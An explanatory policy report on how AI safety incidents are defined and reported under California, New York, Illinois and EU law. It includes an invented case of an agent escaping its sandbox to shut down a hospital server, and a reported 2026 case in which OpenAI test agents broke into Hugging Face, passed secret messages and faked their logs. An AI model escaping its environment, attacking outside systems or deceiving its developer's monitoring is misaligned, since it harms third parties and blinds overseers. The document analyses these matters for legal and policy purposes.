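# What counts as a safety matter in AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside investigation

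## What does the definition of safety decide?

AI safety disclosure means passing information about dangerous AI behaviour from the companies that build AI systems to governments, researchers and the public. Laws, employment contracts and company policies all affect it. The companies that train the largest general-purpose models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) do much of their testing in private and hold the records of what went wrong. Outsiders usually learn of a failure only if a rule requires the company to tell them, an employee speaks up, or someone else discovers it independently. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on this since 2024. Every such rule must specify the events or subjects it covers, but the usual terms ("safety", "harm", "danger", "incident") have no settled meaning. As of July 2025, even an AI "incident" had no consensus definition,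 according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Four uses of a definition

A definition of safety can do legal work in four places:

- A duty to report. A company must tell an authority about any event that meets a stated condition, the reporting trigger.
- A protection for employees who speak. An employer may not punish staff for passing on certain information, or silence them by contract. Lawyers call the range of protected subjects the material scope. (The 2024 disputes over OpenAI's exit agreements with departing staff belong here.)
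- A permission for outsiders to investigate. Researchers who probe a company's models without its consent risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise or a rule that shields them as long as they act in good faith and stay within the research it covers.
- An exemption that lets a company withhold. A company that has to publish a document may cut passages, or redact them, on the ground that their release would be dangerous.

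*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which applies to companies that train models above a set amount of computing power, contains three of the four. It requires those companies to report "critical safety incidents", a closed list of four types of event. It protects some of their employees when they warn of a danger to "public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. It also lets the companies redact what they must to protect, among other things, "public safety". The act defines a critical safety incident at length but does not define public safety. Members of the public may report an incident to the state, but the act gives outside researchers no right to examine a company's models or logs.

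A broad definition of safety can increase or reduce disclosure, depending on which of these clauses it applies to. Suppose a legislature decides that "safety" includes the emotional harm a chatbot may do to its users. In a reporting duty, that definition requires companies to report cases of emotional harm. In an employee protection or a safe harbour, it protects more people who speak out and more researchers who investigate. But in an exemption, it gives companies another reason to redact documents. So there is no general answer to whether lawmakers should define safety broadly, and a statute that used one broad definition throughout would increase disclosure under some clauses and reduce it under others.

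The *California Constitution* addresses a similar asymmetry by requiring courts to read a law broadly if it furthers the public's right of access to government information, and narrowly if it limits that right. The provision concerns the meetings and papers of public bodies, so it probably does not cover what a private company cuts from its own publications, but the same reasoning applies easily enough to those cuts.

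More information is not always better, though. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defends limiting the reporting duty to serious incidents because authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that require no action from them. This reason for a narrower duty is unrelated to secrecy. It is a much weaker argument against broad employee protection, which doesn't require anyone to report.

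### Harm, hazards and incidents

The most widely shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Experts and policymakers deliberated for over 18 months on its definitions, according to the OECD in *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets them out, following a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments.

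They start from harm and then split events by whether the harm has happened. An AI incident is an event, or a chain of events, in which the building, use or failure of an AI system brings about, directly or indirectly, at least one of these:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and hospitals, whose failure endangers the public);
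- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard, not as an incident. Perset and Aranda add a scale of severity, giving five terms in all.

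| OECD term | Condition |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | One of the four harms could plausibly follow |
| Serious AI hazard | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |
| AI incident | One of the four harms has occurred |
| Serious AI incident | A death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment has occurred |
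| AI disaster | A serious incident has disrupted a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

The plain category of incident is broad. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation. A company can cause an incident before it releases anything, for instance by infringing copyright when it trains a model. Deliberate misuse also counts, and there is no minimum size.

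These definitions are not binding. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address and to decide what "serious" means. The definitions have been stable since. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept both in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 reporting criteria intended for mandatory and voluntary schemes. An OECD (2026) paper on incidents and hazards in the media still uses the same two terms.

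*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses a different working definition of "incident", one that includes near misses as well as harm. Two people who both support incident reporting may therefore disagree about whether a company should report an event that caused no harm, and they may not notice the disagreement for some time because they use the same word.

### Timing, kind, severity and the judge

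Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions for classifying harm, including geographic scale, tangibility and recurrence. A legal definition depends mostly on three choices.

The definition decides, among other things, whether a rule applies only after injury or damage has happened (a harm-based trigger) or as soon as an event shows that harm could occur (a danger-based trigger). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the bill's sponsors narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm" in response to opponents' concerns.

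The definition also decides which kinds of harm must be reported. Under the EU's AI Act, reportable serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the European Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. California's list covers death, injury, large property losses and models that deceive their developer, but not breaches of fundamental rights. A discriminatory hiring tool can therefore be reportable under the EU law but not under California's, however many people it affects.

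The third choice is how severe the harm must be, which lawmakers can set with an adjective or a number. An adjective such as "serious" leaves room for argument in every case. California's act uses numbers, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Such a threshold is easy to apply once the dead and injured are known, but much harder to apply in advance, when a warning would be useful. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, calls the threshold difficult to calculate and worries that it will deter employees from speaking. It adds that, as the act is worded, a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to be enough. Severity can also depend on whether the harm is reversible. The EU definition requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible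 as well as serious, so a very large outage that engineers can fully repair may not qualify.

With all three settled, someone still has to decide whether a given event meets the definition, and who decides matters about as much as the wording. For a reporting duty, the company normally decides. California's reporting form requires a statement of why the incident qualifies, but a company that concludes an event does not qualify files no form, so the authority may never learn of the event. An employee's protection depends instead on whether she had "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger was real, so she can be mistaken and still be protected. For redaction, the company decides, at least at first, which cuts are necessary.

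### An invented example: the hospital booking server

Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. The agent gets out of its test environment through a badly configured connection, reaches a hospital's booking server and shuts it down. Staff book patients on paper for two hours, then restart the server. No data is lost, and nobody is harmed.

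Under the OECD's definitions this is an incident, because the agent disrupted the operation of a hospital. Even if a booking server is too marginal to count as critical infrastructure, the hospital's extra costs would still be harm to property. The event is not a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and the disruption was reversible. It is plausibly also a serious hazard, because the same agent in the same hospital might have reached a system that patients' lives depend on. The event is therefore both a small harm and a near miss for a much worse one.

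The company probably does not have to report the disruption. The European Commission lists "temporary system downtime" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, but the AI Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents, and this disruption was not irreversible. The Act also may not apply to an agent under test. In California, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

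Small changes to the facts would change the EU and Californian answers in different ways. If the shutdown had permanently destroyed patient records, it would probably have met the EU test but would not have met California's. If a patient had suffered a minor injury because of a missed appointment, that might have met California's test but would not have met the EU's test of serious harm to health. If the agent had deceived the company to evade its monitoring, California's duty could apply even without an injury, provided that the company had not set up a test to provoke the deception and that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

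An engineer at the company could quite possibly report the incident, even though the company need not. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, but it is unclear whether an intrusion that no human intended would be one. If the engineer's job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, Senate Bill 53 gives her another route. She would have to argue that an agent that has escaped its developer's control once, and disabled a hospital system for two hours, could do the same to many hospitals at once. If she has reasonable cause to believe that this amounts to a catastrophic risk, and that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger as a result, she may report it to the state's Attorney General. She can't use this route if she thinks the agent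 might kill only five people. By the Institute's account, New York's existing protections cover significant harm to even one person, so an engineer there would have an easier case. A contractor who did the same work in California would have no protection under Senate Bill 53, because legislators removed contractors from it.

An outside researcher is in a weaker position than the engineer. The hospital can show him its server logs, subject to patient privacy, but the company holds the record of what the agent did before it arrived, and nothing in the Californian act entitles him to see it. He could try to reproduce the behaviour on a released version of the model, but whether he may do so safely would depend on the terms of any safe harbour the company offers. A promise that covers only security flaws would protect him if he studied the faulty connection, but perhaps not if he studied why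 the agent went through it. He may also never hear of the case. The OECD's public monitor collects incidents and hazards from news outlets, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so it will not include an event that no journalist has covered.

A company with no duty to disclose the shutdown does not need an exemption to keep quiet about it. Redaction becomes an issue if the episode appears in a document the company must publish, such as the summary of risk assessments that California requires of the largest developers when they release a new model. The company could then cut the description of how the agent got into the server, arguing that someone might copy the method. It would have to describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as the safety concern allows, and keep the full text for five years. It would have more trouble justifying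 the removal of the fact that a hospital lost its booking system for two hours. The company could claim both that the event was too minor to be a critical safety incident and that publishing the details of the method would endanger public safety. Both claims might be right, since a brief outage can do little damage even when the method behind it is dangerous.

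## Which AI incidents must be reported by law?

California's Senate Bill 53 has required the developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents since January 2026. The EU's AI Act has required similar reports from them since August 2025, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The three American laws define a reportable incident in almost the same words. With one exception, they require a report only after a person has died or been injured, or after a very large loss of property. The European definition also depends mainly on harm, but it covers more kinds of harm and sets a much lower threshold.

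### California's four critical safety incidents

Senate Bill 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.)
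2. A catastrophic risk materialises, and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Theft of the weights alone does not meet the first condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under this category unless the theft led to an injury.

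Property damage does not count for reporting under the first category, though summaries of the act disagree about this because the act defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition that governs reports, in the Business and Professions Code, requires death or bodily injury. The second, in the part of the Labor Code that protects employees, also covers damage to or loss of property. If thieves stole a model and used it to empty bank accounts, the model's theft would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the company would not have to report it under the first category. The act gives no reason for the difference, which may be left over from late amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that those amendments narrowed some categories to events that cause harm.

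The second category is ambiguous. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the harm passes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. On a looser reading, it has materialised as soon as the dangerous event happens, so a company would have to report an autonomous cyberattack that killed three people but could have killed hundreds. The strict reading seems to fit the words better, but the act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives the looser reading some support.

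For loss of control, the act requires only "bodily injury", whereas its definition of catastrophic risk requires "serious injury", so one person's sprained wrist would be enough. It is harder to tell what counts as loss of control, because the act doesn't define the term or specify whose control has to fail. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user", so a customer's loss of control probably counts as well.

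Only the deception category is a danger-based trigger, and several conditions narrow it:

- The model has to deceive its developer. A model that deceives a customer or a stranger falls outside.
- The deception has to serve to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that falsely claims to have finished a task, in order to look successful, may not meet this condition.
- Tests designed to provoke deception don't count. This exclusion is narrower than it may look, because it doesn't extend to deception that turns up during a test of something else, such as programming skill.
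- The behaviour has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act does not specify a baseline for the increase or how large an increase is material.

The last condition will probably decide most cases. For example, a company that catches a model disabling its own activity log must judge whether the behavior makes an event with more than 50 casualties materially more likely, and two competent safety teams could easily disagree.

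### The definition of catastrophic risk

The second and fourth categories both depend on this definition, so its limits are also limits on what companies must report. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must be a risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. And the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

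- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some very large harms fit none of these pathways. Suppose criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a payment network, and the attack destroys $2 billion of property. Humans supervised the model throughout, so the second pathway doesn't apply. The model followed its users' instructions, so the third probably doesn't apply either (though one could argue that a model has evaded its developer's control if criminals prompt it to bypass its safeguards). If the criminals had left an agent to carry out the attack by itself, the second pathway would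 clearly apply. The harm must also come from a single incident, so if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, those deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents.

The act excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that a model outputs, if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third exclusion seems to add little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

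Under a further clause, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a fall in a company's share price after a breach doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The act does count intangible property, which probably includes trade secrets, but it gives no method for valuing them. It also doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". A company that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster with 10,000 deaths can't tell from the text whether that is a catastrophic risk.

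### Deadlines, contents and penalties in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

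The 24-hour rule looks like a second danger-based trigger, but it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and starts changing the settings on a hospital's infusion pumps. Nurses notice, and no patient has come to harm yet. The loss of control has not caused death or injury, so it is not a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour rule does not apply however imminent the risk is. The company would have a duty under this act only if the agent had also deceived it in the way the fourth category describes. (Any sensible company would call the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it to.)

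The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event was associated with the company's internal use of a model. The act doesn't require the company to explain the cause, hand over logs or describe what it has done to prevent the event from happening again. If the company learns more later, it may amend its report but doesn't have to.

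All frontier developers have this duty, including a start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold. But the act's penalty for failing to report applies only to a "large frontier developer", one that had annual revenue above $500 million together with its affiliates. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly committee.

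Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are due whether or not an incident has occurred. The state could therefore learn of a near miss that the company doesn't have to report, if the assessment covers it and the summary mentions it.

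### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article. The original's list of incidents was wider and, according to the National Law Review, included the escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls.

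The new definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) reproduce California's four categories of incident, three pathways and three exclusions, as well as its thresholds of 50 people, $1 billion and 10²⁶ operations. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, notes that New York, like California, leaves out losses in the value of equity. Wiley Rein's summary of the third pathway says that evasion of control must show materially increased catastrophic risk, but the statute applies that condition only to the deception category.

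The main difference from California is the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The reasonable-belief standard may matter more than the shorter deadline. In California, a company that suspects an incident could argue that it has not yet "discovered" one and spend weeks investigating before the 15 days begin. In New York, the 72 hours would start once the company had enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if its investigation had only just begun.

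Under New York's act, developers report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent risk is the same as California's, and Wiley Rein reads the act as requiring a company that has alerted the police within 24 hours to also report to the office within 72 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Unlike California's act, New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research.

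New York also allows broader changes to its rules than California does. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to only the three definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers. New York's office may recommend changes to any part of the article in its annual report. According to Wiley Rein, it can also issue regulations that add reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It is uncertain whether the office could use this power to make companies report near misses, since the statute itself defines a critical safety incident.

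Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the same definitions. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The penalties match New York's.

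Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the company's published safety framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk and must include how it identifies critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore find that this identification process is poor or that the company doesn't follow it. The law doesn't expressly require the auditor to check whether the company should have reported a particular event, but it is the only one of the three state laws under which an outsider regularly examines how a company makes that decision.

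All three laws allow a developer to comply with a federal reporting rule instead, if the state has designated one that is at least as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act's equivalent term is "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

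- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss, so a single death is enough. The word "indirectly" covers harm that happens through a person's decision, such as when a doctor relies on a system that missed a tumour on a medical scan. The item on fundamental rights doesn't require the infringement to be serious. But all four items describe results, so a system that behaves dangerously without causing any of them has not caused a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning for authorities among the purposes that the European Commission gives for reporting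 serious incidents, but under this definition authorities get a warning about a system only after it has done some harm.

Two separate duties use the definition. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those built into products like medical devices. According to Latham & Watkins, the provider must notify the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

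Article 73 of the AI Act requires less reporting from some providers that already report incidents under other EU laws. Banks and insurers, for example, report major computer failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that they must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals.

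Companies preparing for Article 73 have had to work from draft guidance. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran until 7 November 2025, and the Commission's page still listed the documents as drafts on 30 May 2026. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Unless the Commission has finalised the guidance since May, its interpretation of the definition is still provisional. Even final guidance would not bind the courts.

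The start date has also moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the AI Omnibus, attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that were not ready in time. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules were originally due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

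Article 73 is arguably already in force, though this probably makes no practical difference. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems, and the *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned. But the reporting duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply until the later dates.

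### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The most important duty for the companies behind chatbots and coding agents is in Article 55, and it has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Providers report to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

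Article 55 doesn't give a number of days. The numbers come from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents and sets limits for the first report according to what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Result | Limit for the first report |
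|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

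The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 3(49), and it is where the Code differs most from California law. A company that has signed the Code should report the theft of its model's weights to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt. In California, the same company would have nothing to report under the category on weights. However, the legal duty concerns "serious incidents", and a company could argue that a voluntary code can't widen a statutory definition, so it must report a breach only if the breach also causes one of the harms in Article 3(49). The AI Office could reply that the theft of weights is itself a serious harm to property, or that the company promised to follow the Code. A provider that has not signed has made no such promise, and it has no fixed deadline, only a duty to report without undue delay.

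A report under the Code must also contain much more than a Californian one. It must cover the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. It must also include any patterns from the company's monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. These laws and codes rarely mention near misses, and even here a company has to supply the data only after a serious incident.

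The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the information Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Act legal adds that the Commission does not regard filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That reassurance may matter because the possible fines are large. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

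### The five duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Harms covered | Severity | Time limit | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm, except for dangerous deception of the developer | Death, bodily injury, very large property loss | Any bodily injury for weights and loss of control; otherwise tied to the catastrophic thresholds (over 50 people or $1 billion) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Reports exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
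| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt; yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt; yearly summary from 2029 |
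| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Harm | Death, health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | One death; otherwise "serious", and also irreversible for infrastructure; no minimum for rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Harm; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | As in Article 73, plus cybersecurity breaches under the Code | As in Article 73 | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No duty to publish reports |

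A company that operates in all these places will need to design its internal process around the strictest rule on each point. The shortest deadline is the 24-hour limit in the three American laws, which applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The next shortest are the Code's two days for infrastructure and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The European definition is the strictest on the range of harms. The only thing the American laws cover that the European rules do not expressly cover is a model's deception of its own developer. If a company discovered that its model had been evading its monitoring for months, with no injury and no breach, it could have to report this in California but not in the European Union.

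### Reports filed so far

Very little is public about the reports companies have made. California's portal accepts confidential submissions from developers and members of the public, but Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no number of reports. The first official figures should come in the agency's summary for the Legislature and the Governor, which is due from 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have no reports yet because their laws have not taken effect.

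In Europe, the AI Office could have received reports under Article 55 at any time since August 2025, but neither the article nor the Code requires it to publish how many it receives.

The Californian summary may not reveal much either. It must be anonymised and aggregated, and it covers only incidents that the agency has reviewed. The agency has to review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review one from the public. Few companies train models above the threshold, so almost any detail about an incident might identify the company responsible. This will give officials a reason to keep the description vague. If the summary contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none happened or whether companies decided that what did happen fell outside the four categories.

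## Did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A California official later said that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. California has four reporting categories, and he was almost certainly right about those that require an injury or an enormous loss. But evidence that came out after he spoke makes the answer much less clear for the category that covers models deceiving their developer.

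### The attack and its disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and had tried to cut them off from the open internet. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made widely available on 9 July, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, and another was more capable and unreleased. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the environment or attack a real company.

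| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous AI agent breached its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| 10 August | A California official says that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold |
| 26 August | Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish what they found in OpenAI's records |
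| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from the company's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The first accounts made the attack look smaller than it was. In July, KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office puts the length at roughly two and a half days. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that about 1,200 agents had come across a shared message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A company that filed a report within California's 15 days might well have described a much smaller event and would have had no duty to correct it later.

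### The categories that require harm

Senate Bill 53's reporting duty applies to all of a developer's frontier models, released or not, so it covers models that a company is still testing. The reporting form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The Californian act is an exception in this respect, at least on paper. Peter Wallich, a policy expert who used to work for the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation leaves out what companies do with their models internally.

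*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the same month as the attack, concludes that the three categories requiring actual harm do not apply. The model-weights category is the easiest to rule out, because it requires a death or an injury and no public account mentions one.

"Loss of control" is the best ordinary description of the event. The agents were somewhere OpenAI did not want them, doing something it had not asked for, and OpenAI says it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The Attorney General's complaint also uses the phrase. But under the act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one apparently caused neither.

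Whether the attack counts as a catastrophic risk that materialised depends on how the definition is read. The attack matches two of the three listed pathways, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the models evaded their developer's control. On the strict reading, the harm must also exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. The looser reading requires only that a dangerous event of the listed kind happened and did some harm, and Hugging Face did bear real costs. OpenAI could still argue that breaking into this particular company was never going to cause a catastrophe. The state could reply that many developers build on what Hugging Face hosts, so tampering there might have spread widely. The strength of that reply would depend on what the agents could have changed while they were inside.

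### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category doesn't require harm, but the deception has to target the developer's controls or monitoring, happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might have met one or more of these conditions, but found it much less clear that it met all three.

There was little evidence about whether the agents had been deceptive in July. They had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public reports didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they did.

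The August findings supplied some of what was missing. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is clearly a deceptive technique, but it counts under the act only if the agents used it to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. If they faked entries to make a test result look legitimate, OpenAI could argue that the deception was meant to improve their score and had nothing to do with escaping oversight. This argument seems weak, because an agent that hides how it got its answers also hides that it broke out to get them.

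The text of the law doesn't support KQED's report that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In the copy of the act in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. KQED itself reported that OpenAI's test measured hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, since to their knowledge nobody designed the test with an attack on a real company in mind.

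The best defence of KQED's reading is that a company that removes a model's safeguards and asks it to hack is inviting it to get past controls. But the company is inviting the model to get past a practice target's defences, and the act is about the developer's own controls. And if the act excluded everything that happens during an evaluation, OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if its agents had killed someone.

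Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, an increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of what it does on its own, and an attack with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

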